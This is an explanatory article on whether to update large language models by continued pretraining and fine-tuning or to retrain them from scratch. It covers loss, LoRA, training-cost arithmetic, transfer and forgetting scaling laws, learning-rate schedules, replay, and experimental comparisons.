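# Fine-tuning or training from scratch: how large AI models are updated, and what it means for the companies that build them

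## What it means to update a model, and what training costs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. What it can do depends on its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that hold what it has learned. The biggest models have over a trillion weights, and finding good values for them is slow and expensive. A trained model then goes out of date, because its weights stay fixed while the world changes. A developer who wants a more current or more capable model can train a new one from scratch or train the existing weights further, usually for a small fraction of the original cost. There is much less agreement about what further training can achieve than about its lower cost, and the results depend a lot on what the developer wants to add.

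### From random weights to a released model

Training begins with pretraining, the broadest stage. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer fills the model with random weights and feeds it text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The training program computes an error by comparing those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual text more likely. It repeats this with more text, and leading models go through tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools.

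The error has a precise definition, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.3, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Averaging over all T tokens in a text gives the loss of the model on that text:

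L = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(token t | all the tokens before it)

Lower loss is better. Researchers also call loss log-perplexity, and it has become the standard gauge of how good a pretrained model is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that OpenAI and its competitors should all track it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on anything that happens in the later stages of training. Loss also measures prediction, so it doesn't directly count how many tasks a model can complete.

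Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but is bad at following instructions or holding a conversation. Post-training turns it into something useful. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes the usual order. The developer first trains the base model on instructions paired with good responses. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and code, from an automatic check. The developer then tests the model and releases it.

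In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. If that were strictly true, a small round of training late in the process would be a poor way to add new facts. But it is a rule of thumb, and experiments are needed to show how far it holds.

A model's knowledge is already out of date at release, because the developer has to stop collecting data well beforehand to leave time for training and testing. Conversations with users do not change the model's weights, so they do not update what it learned in training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a model profile from an independent testing company, lists its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, as April 2026, about five months before release. The cutoff is imprecise in practice, because people go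 on writing about an event for years, and the training data of a model trained shortly afterwards includes only a small, early part of that writing.

### The options for updating

The most thorough way to update a model is to train from scratch, starting with random weights and using all the data, old and new. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien et al., 2024) describes this as the normal practice at the time, but wasteful, because each new version has to relearn everything the last version had learned.

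Their alternative is continued pretraining, in which the developer takes an existing base model and continues next-token prediction on a large amount of new text, which here means at least 100 billion tokens per round. Ibrahim and colleagues name two ways this can go wrong. The model may adapt poorly to the new text, partly because developers shrink the size of each weight adjustment towards the end of pretraining, so if training resumes at that point, the weights barely change. Or the model may adapt well but lose earlier knowledge and skills, which is called forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old training data in with the new. Continued pretraining produces another base model, so the developer generally has to repeat the post-training before anyone can use it.

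Fine-tuning is smaller-scale further training of existing weights on a targeted set of examples, such as a few thousand legal questions with sample answers. People also use the word loosely for any further training, including continued pretraining, which causes confusion when someone asks whether "fine-tuning" can keep a model current.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. This takes a lot of memory, and each adapted version is a complete copy of the model. One copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce these demands, and it has since become the leading memory-saving form of fine-tuning.

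LoRA relies on the fact that a model stores most of its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Take one such matrix W, with d_out rows and d_in columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all d_out × d_in numbers in it. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has d_out rows and r columns, while A has r rows and d_in columns. The rank r is small, often between 1 and a few hundred. Practitioners also multiply BA by a constant, which affects how fast the model learns. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. Training changes only A and B, which cuts the count of trained numbers per matrix from d_in × d_out to r × (d_in + d_out) (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026).

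One of GPT-3's attention matrices measures 12,288 by 12,288, so it holds about 151 million weights. At rank 4, LoRA trains 98,304 numbers instead. Adapting two matrices in each of the model's 96 layers this way means training about 19 million numbers, or 0.01% of the model. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the developer can add BA to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

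LoRA assumes that the change a model needs is simple compared with the model. That's plausible for a narrow task, but much less so for hundreds of billions of tokens of new text. Thinking Machines Lab notes general agreement that LoRA falls behind full training once the data exceed what the added matrices can hold. Raising the rank increases that capacity but reduces the savings. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, rank 1 means training about 3 million numbers, and rank 256 means training 700 million.

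Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its weights. A search system finds text relevant to each question and adds it to the model's input. Keeping the system current means updating a collection of documents, which any company with a database knows how to do. The expense moves from training to use, because the model has to process the extra text with every question.

### New facts, new skills, or a stronger base

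Someone who asks for an "updated" model might want any of three things. The first is new facts, such as who won an election, the current tax rate, or which functions the latest version of a software library contains. The second is a new skill, such as writing in a programming language that was rare in the original data or working through a long task with a particular set of tools. The third and most ambitious is a stronger base model, which does better on all kinds of tasks, including ones that nobody trained it for. Its loss on general text should also be lower.

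In practice, a method can achieve one of these without achieving another. Retrieval can supply a fact that the model lacks, but it doesn't change the base model. A few thousand examples may be enough to teach a format or a style of reasoning, but that wouldn't show that the same method can teach a year's worth of news. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish continued pretraining, which is mostly about absorbing knowledge, from continued fine-tuning, which aims to adapt the model to particular tasks without damaging its existing abilities.

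Further training normally keeps the model's size and internal design fixed. A developer who starts over can change both, and can also use what the field has since learned about preparing data and running the training. A new model may therefore be better than the old one for reasons unrelated to how recent its data are, and anyone comparing an "updated" model with a "new" one has to identify which reasons apply.

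### What a training run costs

There is a simple rule for the amount of computation in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* traces the rule to papers from 2020 and 2022, and researchers still use it. The 6 covers a forward and a backward pass, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. For each token, the forward pass takes 2 operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many: 2 to carry the error signal back through the layers and 2 to work out how the weight should change. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models N counts only the active ones.

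Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13). Training the same model on a further 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.3% as much.

The example describes a substantial model, but not an especially large one. Chinchilla, a well-known research model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By the same rule, training it took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifteenth of the example's total. Kaplan puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, which is about eleven times the example's total.

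Converting FLOP to dollars requires the chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the training run achieves, and the chip's rental price. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for this work, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. If the run achieves 40% of that and the chip rents for $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. At that rate, the original pretraining costs roughly $12.5 million and the further training roughly $170,000.

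Both assumptions are on the generous side. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that Chinese developers get only 15% to 35% out of the H800, a version of the chip with slower memory and connections. As for the price, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from a newsletter on the chip industry, has one-year H100 contracts rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. List prices in October 2026 ran from about $4 to $6 at several cloud providers, according to IntuitionLabs. A pessimistic version of the sum looks quite different in dollars:

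| | Tokens | FLOP | Cost at 40% use and $2 an hour | Cost at 15% use and $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | $12.5 million | $67 million |
| Further training | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | $170,000 | $890,000 |

The ratio stays at 1.3% whatever the chips cost, because it depends only on the number of tokens. An update is cheap mainly because it uses few tokens. LoRA mainly saves memory and wouldn't lower the ratio much. It skips most of the work of calculating weight changes, but the text still has to pass through the whole model, and the error signal still has to come back. That leaves about 4 of the 6 operations. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab results, gives a matching figure of about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

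The sum covers only rented chips for one successful run. It leaves out staff, failed runs, post-training, and the experiments a developer uses to decide what to run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including post-training, made up only about 10% to 23% of research computing spending at three AI companies. The omitted costs also don't necessarily shrink when a model is trained on fewer tokens. Suppose post-training costs $2 million whether the base model is new or updated. The update then costs $2.17 million and the new model $14.5 million, so the update's cost rises from 1.3% to 15% of the new model's. If the two models are equally good, the update is still much better value.

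If $170,000 of further training produces as good a model as another $12.5 million run would, then a trained model is a lasting asset that needs some upkeep. Otherwise, the developer has to replace the model and pay most of the training cost again each time.

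## What theory predicts about reusing old weights

A model that can predict English text has learned abilities that also apply to other kinds of text, such as matching a closing bracket to an opening one, keeping track of what each name refers to, and continuing a list in the same format. Predicting Python code requires all of these. If a developer trains the model on Python, the weights behind these abilities are already in place and the model only has to learn what is particular to Python, whereas a model with random weights has to learn everything from the Python data.

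Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this head start in units of data. They trained models of many sizes on Python, some from random weights and some from weights already pretrained on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple law:

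D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The constants k, α and β are fitted to the experiments. For the move from text to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the law gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, so pretraining was worth nearly 500 times the Python the model actually had. The measured curve gives closer to 1,000 times, so the fit is only good to within a factor of about two. With 100 times as much Python, the same model's D_T rises to about 330 million characters, but that is only 11 times the real data. Because the multiplier drops quickly as the new data grows, it is risky to extrapolate from small fine-tuning jobs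 to an update with hundreds of billions of tokens.

The law multiplies data and model size together, so a bigger model gains more from each new character. Since β is about twice α, making the model 10 times bigger helps about as much as collecting 100 times more Python. With a fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size, while pretrained models kept improving.

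Transfer also depends on how similar the old data is to the new. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed the same. For the small model above, that nearly quadruples the effective data transferred. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among human languages in 774 training runs. Their law counts each token in another language as some fraction of a token in the target language, with a separate fraction for the languages that matter most. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other. But even pairs of languages with the same script had a slightly negative score on average, which means that training on both at once did more harm than good. Longpre and colleagues also fitted a formula for the compute at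 which the better choice switches between fine-tuning a multilingual model and pretraining from scratch.

Pretraining can help only so much on a new task, even with unlimited pretraining data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines this limit as the "transfer gap". Adding more of the old text won't help if that kind of text doesn't contain what the task needs.

Old weights can seem worth only a small fraction of the compute used to train them when they are judged on one new body of text. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) takes a model with 8 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, measures its loss on the new text, and estimates that a run on that text alone would need 7.0 × 10^20 FLOP to reach the same loss. By the 6 × N × D rule, the actual pretraining took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, some 400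 times more. The estimate uses the loss before any further training, so it misses abilities that become useful only once the model has adapted a little. It also leaves out anything the model can do outside the new text, although most of the original spending went toward those abilities.

### Why learning the new damages the old

In a language model, the same weights help predict Python, French and tax law, and none are set aside for new knowledge. Each training step changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch of text.

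A bit of calculus shows when this causes forgetting. Let g_new be the gradient on the new text, a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let g_old be the same list for the old text. In its simplest form, a training step subtracts η × g_new from the weights, where η is the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each step. For a small step, the loss on the old text then changes by about

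−η × (g_old · g_new)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the lists mostly point the same way, the old loss falls too, and learning Python makes the model slightly better at English. If they point in opposite directions, the old loss rises. Ordinary training on new text has no way to correct for this, because it never computes g_old.

Further training can harm a well-trained model more than a poorly trained one. Long pretraining makes most of the easy improvements on the old text, so g_old is small and no small change to the weights would help much. Most large changes make the model worse on that text.

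Chen and colleagues call this overwriting "collision" and describe two ways to avoid it. One is isolation, which puts the new learning into added weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. That protects old knowledge but can weaken the transfer that made the old weights worth keeping. The other is fusion, which trains on old and new data together, and replay is the main example. If a fraction p of each batch is old text, the step includes p × g_old, a term that always pushes the old loss down. According to *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), new data that differs a lot from the pretraining text causes the most forgetting and also benefits the most from replay.

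The order of the data also matters. In *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on 159 subject areas, one after another, without replay. When similar subjects followed each other, the smallest model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) improved by an average of 8.4 points on each subject just after training on it, but only 0.4 points of that remained by the end of the sequence. When the subjects came in random order, the same model improved by 6.9 points and kept 5.4. A plausible explanation is that a long run of similar subjects keeps moving the weights in the same direction, while a random order moves them back and forth. These were small models from 2019, and the smallest ones both learned and forgot the most, so the numbers probably overstate the problem for a large model.

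### Why a finished model is slow to learn

Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because a high rate makes fast progress but keeps the weights bouncing around a good solution, while a low rate lets them settle. Anyone who trains the finished model further can keep the rate low, which makes the model learn slowly, or raise it again and risk the model forgetting more of what it has learned.

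Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, put both effects into one formula. They pretrained models with 106 million to 1.7 billion weights on general web text, continued on a more knowledge-heavy collection, and tracked the loss on both throughout. The loss at any point during the continued training is

L = L0 + A × (S_old + S_new)^−α − C1 × R_old − C2 × R_new + B × (1 − (1 + E × S_new)^−β)

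S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps in a stage, a rough measure of how far training could have moved the weights. R measures how much the developer has lowered the learning rate in that stage. The remaining letters are fitted constants, with separate values for the old text and the new. Everything before the term with B is the loss the model would have reached if the data had not changed. The term with B is the effect of switching to the new text, which raises the loss on the old text and lowers it on the new.

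The effect of the switch grows with S_new, which creates the trade-off. A higher peak learning rate makes the model learn the new text faster but also raises its loss on the old text. Ibrahim and colleagues got the least forgetting by leaving the learning rate at its low final value. Replay reduces the effect of the switch on both kinds of text, so it slows both learning and forgetting. According to *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024), how gradually the developer raises the rate again hardly affects the final loss.

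The formula also explains why a finished model is a poor starting point. Lowering the learning rate greatly reduces loss, and Wang and colleagues found that loss on the new text often falls further if the rate is lowered while the model is training on that text. A finished model has already been through this reduction on the old data. Models that still had a high learning rate at the end of pretraining reached a lower loss on the new text, even when the researchers raised the rate again for all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of open-weight models also release a version from before the final reduction. A company that built its own model can keep a copy from that point, which gives it an advantage over anyone outside the company who adapts the model.

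Loss on the old text can sometimes recover if training continues for long enough. With longer training, it approaches the loss the model would have had if it had trained on the new data all along. If the model's original loss on the old text was lower than that, no amount of further training on the new data will restore it. This is almost certainly the case for a model with trillions of tokens of general pretraining when the new data is narrow, such as a collection of legal documents. A year of fresh web text with some replay is a much smaller change, because most of it resembles what the model already knows. The theory therefore suggests that a broad annual refresh is more likely to work than turning a general model into a specialist that is still good at everything else.

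### Diminishing returns on old weights

Hernandez and colleagues found cases in which pretraining hurt. Their smallest models, with about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Training the pretrained ones on 10 or even 100 times the data they should have needed didn't close the gap. The researchers called this "ossification". They didn't try very hard to eliminate it through tuning, and they warned that large models might behave differently.

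Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied the problem in over 450 runs, with models of up to 1 billion weights. They pretrained each model on D1 tokens of web text and then trained it on D2 further tokens, either of code or mathematics at the same size, or of web text after making the model larger. This law fitted best:

L = A × D1^−α1 × D2^−(α2 − α3 × ln D1) + E

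D1 appears twice in the law, with opposing effects. More old training gives the model a head start by lowering the loss when the second stage begins. But it also makes the exponent on D2 smaller, so each new token lowers the loss by less. This second effect was modest when the model stayed the same size, where leaving it out of the law raised the prediction error for code by a third. For models doubled in size by copying their layers, leaving it out nearly tripled the error.

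In Liew and Kato's fits, the exponent reaches zero at roughly 10^17 old tokens, far more than anyone has. If the fits held, going from 1 trillion to 15 trillion old tokens would reduce the exponent by about a quarter. That is far outside the range of their experiments, and they expect the law to break down at some point, so the estimate is only a rough indication that the slowdown exists but isn't severe.

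The cause is unclear. The same law held when old data made up a quarter of the new training mix, and when the base model was saved before the final reduction in learning rate, so forgetting and the learning-rate schedule can't fully explain it. Liew and Kato also found larger gradients in the models with more pretraining. They suggest that long training leaves the weights in a steep, sensitive spot where further progress is difficult.

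Old weights can also be used to start a larger model. If this worked well, it would remove one of the main reasons to train from scratch, but the evidence here is less encouraging. In Liew and Kato's comparison, a 1-billion-weight model grown from one half its size was ahead at first, but the same model trained from scratch eventually overtook it. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), Mallik, Janowski and colleagues tried several ways of growing a model. The best one multiplied the old weights by 0.4, filled the new positions with zeros, and added random noise to everything. This ruined the model's initial performance, but it learned better afterwards than models grown by a method designed to preserve that performance.

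However, the benefit shrank when a model more than doubled in size, and doubling was the most reliable choice. The benefit was also largest in runs with fewer than 20 training tokens per weight and faded in longer ones. The model in the earlier cost example has 100 billion active weights and 15 trillion training tokens, or 150 tokens per active weight. Mallik and colleagues only went up to 1.2 billion weights, but if the pattern holds for larger models, growing an old model would save little or nothing at that budget.

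### When starting over is cheaper

Suppose a developer has a model trained on D1 tokens and wants one that also covers D2 new tokens. Continuing costs D2 tokens of training. Starting from scratch costs D1 + D2. But the field has improved since the first run, and a fresh start may be able to use methods that don't work on the old weights. If those methods make training e times as efficient, the fresh start costs the equivalent of (D1 + D2)/e. It is cheaper when

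(D1 + D2)/e < D2, or e > (D1 + D2)/D2

With 15 trillion old tokens and 1 trillion new ones, e has to exceed 16. With 5 trillion new ones, it only has to exceed 4. The model's size is the same in both options, so it cancels out.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that, as methods improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The paper combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. Within a family of models built by the same methods, that number rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Among the most capable models, it also rose by 0.297 a year beyond what extra compute could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives the factor of about 6.

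At that rate, e reaches 4 after about 9 months and 16 after about 19 months. But the rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50 times a year, mostly because they could estimate the effect of compute from only three model families, all Meta's Llama models. Their estimate is 4 times a year using Llama 2 and 20 using Llama 3.1, and they trust the Llama 3.1 figure less.

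A bigger problem is that some of the sixfold gain is also available without starting afresh. Ho and colleagues' measure covers better data as well as better algorithms, and a developer can use better data in continued training too. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in their data was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning in post-training, which a developer can apply to an old base model. If some improvement makes both options s times as efficient, the comparison becomes (D1 + D2)/(e × s) against D2/s, and s cancels. Only the gains that the old weights can't use count towards e. Those include a new internal design, a different way of splitting text into tokens, and the benefit of training on cleaner data from the start.

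Nobody has measured how much of the yearly gain is exclusive in this sense. If it is half (on a logarithmic scale, so that e grows by √6, or about 2.4 times a year), the waits double:

| Yearly growth in e | Wait with 1 trillion new tokens | Wait with 5 trillion new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times (Llama 3.1 estimate, all exclusive) | 11 months | 6 months |
| 6 times (central estimate, all exclusive) | 19 months | 9 months |
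| 2.4 times (half exclusive) | 37 months | 19 months |
| 1.6 times (a quarter exclusive) | 74 months | 37 months |

But some drawbacks of continued training shorten the wait. If a quarter of the continued training is replay, covering 1 trillion new tokens takes 1.33 trillion tokens of training, and the threshold for e drops from 16 to 12. At sixfold yearly growth, that shortens the wait from 19 months to 17. The saturation that Liew and Kato found would shorten it further, since an old model learns a little less from each token than the simple sum assumes.

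e keeps growing even when the developer updates the model, because the updated model still has the old design. Suppose a developer adds 1 trillion tokens every year. If half of the sixfold gain is exclusive, e is about 15 after three years and the threshold is 18, so updating is still cheaper. After four years, e is 36 and the threshold is 19, so the developer should start over. If the whole gain is exclusive, it should start over after two years.

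All of this assumes that the developer wants to add only a small amount of text to what its model has already been trained on. A developer has less reason to keep its old weights if it plans to train on much more text than last time. With 15 trillion old tokens and 45 trillion new ones, reusing the old model saves only a quarter of the training, so training from scratch takes less compute once e exceeds 1.33. At sixfold growth a year, e reaches that level in about two months, or four if only half of the gain is exclusive.

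## Experiments comparing continued pretraining with a fresh start

The break-even calculations above assume that an updated model ends up as good as one trained from scratch on the same text. Researchers can test this by pretraining a model on an old collection of text, continuing its training on a new one, and comparing it with a model of the same size and design that started from random weights.

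The result depends heavily on what text the model trained from scratch gets. If it gets only the new text, it is easy to beat because the updated model has also trained on the old text. Training it on the old and new text together provides a harder and more useful baseline, since a developer who started over would do the same.

### Raising the learning rate, lowering it and replaying old text

In continued pretraining, developers usually raise the finished model's low learning rate again (re-warming), lower it over the course of the new training (re-decaying), and mix in some of the earlier training data (replay).

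Ibrahim and colleagues give a typical set of numbers. In their original pretraining, the learning rate peaked at 3 × 10^−4 and ended at 3 × 10^−5. To update the model, they loaded its weights and raised the rate back to the peak over the first 1% of the new training steps. They then lowered it along a cosine curve:

η = η_min + ½ × (η_max − η_min) × (1 + cos(π × p))

Here η_max is the peak rate, η_min is the final rate, and p is the fraction of the remaining steps that the run has completed. The rate stays near the peak at first, passes 1.65 × 10^−4 at the halfway point, and levels off near 3 × 10^−5.

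For replay, the researchers replaced a fixed share of the new text in every batch with old text, so that the amount of compute stayed the same. A run of 300 billion tokens with 5% replay contains 285 billion new tokens and 15 billion old ones.

How gradually the learning rate rises makes little difference. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, tried spreading the rise over 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the run. Jumping straight to the peak made the loss spike, but after 50 billion tokens all four models had about the same loss. The height of the peak matters more. As expected, a higher peak helped the model learn the new data but made it forget more of the old.

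Re-warming a model, which means raising its learning rate again, can damage its old knowledge even without new text. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed a model and kept training it on the same collection, its loss rose by as much as 0.1. Switching to a different collection with the same learning rates raised the loss on the old text by as much as 0.35. So somewhat under a third of the initial damage seems to come from re-warming itself, and the models were slow to recover from it.

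One way around this is to hold the learning rate of the main copy of the model at a constant, moderate level through every update. For each release, the developer makes a copy, lowers the rate on the copy, and releases that. The next update starts from the main copy, so it needs no re-warming. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this on three successive batches of 100 billion tokens and got about the same loss as with repeated re-warming. All three batches came from the same collection, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the text changes.

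### A single update

Gupta and colleagues tested re-warming and re-decaying without replay. They started from Pythia 410M, an open-weight model with 410 million weights. Its developers had pretrained it on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection from 2020. Gupta and colleagues continued pretraining it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a 2023 collection that draws on similar sources. Their baseline was a model trained from random weights on SlimPajama alone.

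On SlimPajama, all of the re-warmed models beat the model trained from scratch. A model kept at its low final learning rate led for the first 100 billion tokens, but the model trained from scratch had overtaken it by 200 billion. A developer with only a modest amount of new text may therefore do better without re-warming.

This baseline was an easy one to beat, because it had trained on only half as many tokens as the updated models, which had trained on about 600 billion in all. The result still shows that the old weights were helping after almost as much new training as old. That was uncertain beforehand, because Hernandez and colleagues had found pretraining harmful in their smallest models. But the updated models also got worse on the Pile, and Gupta and colleagues had no model trained on both collections to compare them with.

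Ibrahim and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, added that model. They pretrained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and then continued on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text. The baseline for each was a model trained from scratch on the old and new text mixed together, 600 billion tokens in one case and 500 billion in the other. These are the final losses for models with 405 million weights:

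| New text | Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on the new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama | Updated, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| SlimPajama | Updated, 1% replay | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| SlimPajama | Updated, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| SlimPajama | Updated, 50% replay | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.35 |
| SlimPajama | From scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| German | Updated, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
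| German | Updated, 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| German | Updated, 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| German | Updated, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| German | Updated, 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| German | From scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

The model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 before further training. Without replay, switching to SlimPajama raised it by 0.27, and switching to German raised it by 1.39. Replaying very small amounts of old text prevented much of this increase. With 1% replay, the SlimPajama run included only 3 billion old tokens, yet loss on the Pile rose by only a third as much. In the German run, 1% replay roughly halved the increase, and the model needed 25% replay to match the average loss of the model trained from scratch.

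With 25% replay, the updated model had about the same average as the fresh one, but it was 0.07 worse on the Pile and 0.09 better on German. A company whose customers mostly write in English might not want that. But at 50% replay, the updated model was slightly better than the fresh one on both, despite training on only half as much German. This may be because all of the updated model's German came in the final part of training, including the period when the falling learning rate locks in what a model has learned, whereas the fresh model's German was spread over the whole run.

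The small updated models also did about as well on benchmarks as those trained from scratch. With 5% replay, the SlimPajama model averaged 35.1% on a set of English tests, against 34.3% for the model trained from scratch. The German model with 25% replay tied with its baseline on the English tests, at about 32.5%, and scored 31.0% against 30.5% on a German test of common sense. Models this small score close to chance on many of the questions, so the losses are better evidence than the benchmark scores.

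Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the SlimPajama experiment with models of about 10 billion weights:

| Training of the 10-billion-weight model | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average of 13 benchmark scores | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 43.5% | 27.3% |
| SlimPajama only | 2.08 | 2.05 | 45.4% | 27.4% |
| Updated, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 47.5% | 29.9% |
| Updated, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 47.7% | 28.8% |
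| From scratch on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 48.0% | 37.8% |

The updated model with replay came within 0.02 of the fresh one on average loss and within 0.3 points on average benchmark score. The only large difference was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, where the fresh model scored 9 points higher. Without MMLU, the updated model averaged 49.3% and the fresh model 48.9%.

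The MMLU gap is hard to interpret. Guessing gets 25%, and only the fresh model had really begun to improve on that. Models often stay near chance on multiple-choice tests for a long time and then improve quickly, so the fresh model may just have reached that point a little earlier. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the result to the small amount of training data and point to a later model, from another group, that improved on MMLU during continued pretraining. They trained each model only once, so they can't rule out luck. But MMLU is the broadest test of knowledge in the set, so a developer would want this result explained before relying on the recipe.

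All of the benchmarks are older than SlimPajama, so they can't show whether the updated models learned anything about recent events. The German experiment also used no model larger than 405 million weights. In the largest use of these methods that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a copy of a model saved before the final reduction in learning rate and continued training it on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language, but nobody trained a fresh model for comparison.

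Updating with SlimPajama took 300 billion tokens of training instead of 600 billion, which saved 50% of the compute. Updating with German took 200 billion instead of 500 billion, which saved 60%. These figures exclude the compute used to train the old model. A developer that also has to train that model uses the same total compute either way, at least for one update.

The saving grows with the number of updates. Suppose a developer collects D tokens of text every year and releases a new version each time. Continuing from the last version with only the new text takes 10 × D tokens of training over ten versions. Starting from scratch each time on all the text collected so far takes D + 2D + … + 10D, or 55 × D.

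### Many updates in a row

That calculation only helps if the model is still good after ten updates. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a short sequence with big changes between the steps. It trained models with between 99 million and 6 billion weights on English, then French, then German, using 100 billion tokens of each. The baseline was a model trained from scratch on all three languages together.

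They combined replay with a second method, which works on the conflict between gradients that causes forgetting. The researchers let the model train normally for k batches, then moved the weights most of the way back to where they had been:

θ ← θ_old + ε × (θ_new − θ_old)

θ_old and θ_new are the weights before and after the k batches. With k = 500 and ε = 0.1, the model keeps a tenth of the movement. Earlier theoretical work had shown that repeating this step favors weights for which the gradients of different batches agree, so that learning from one batch also helps with the others. The step costs almost nothing, because it is one simple operation on the weights every 500 batches.

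For the model with 6 billion weights, the final loss, averaged over the three languages, was 1.47 with no countermeasures, 1.08 with 25% replay, and 0.91 with 25% replay and the averaging step. These three versions averaged 69.3%, 75.5% and 76.8% on three English benchmarks, compared with 76.0% for the baseline trained on everything at once.

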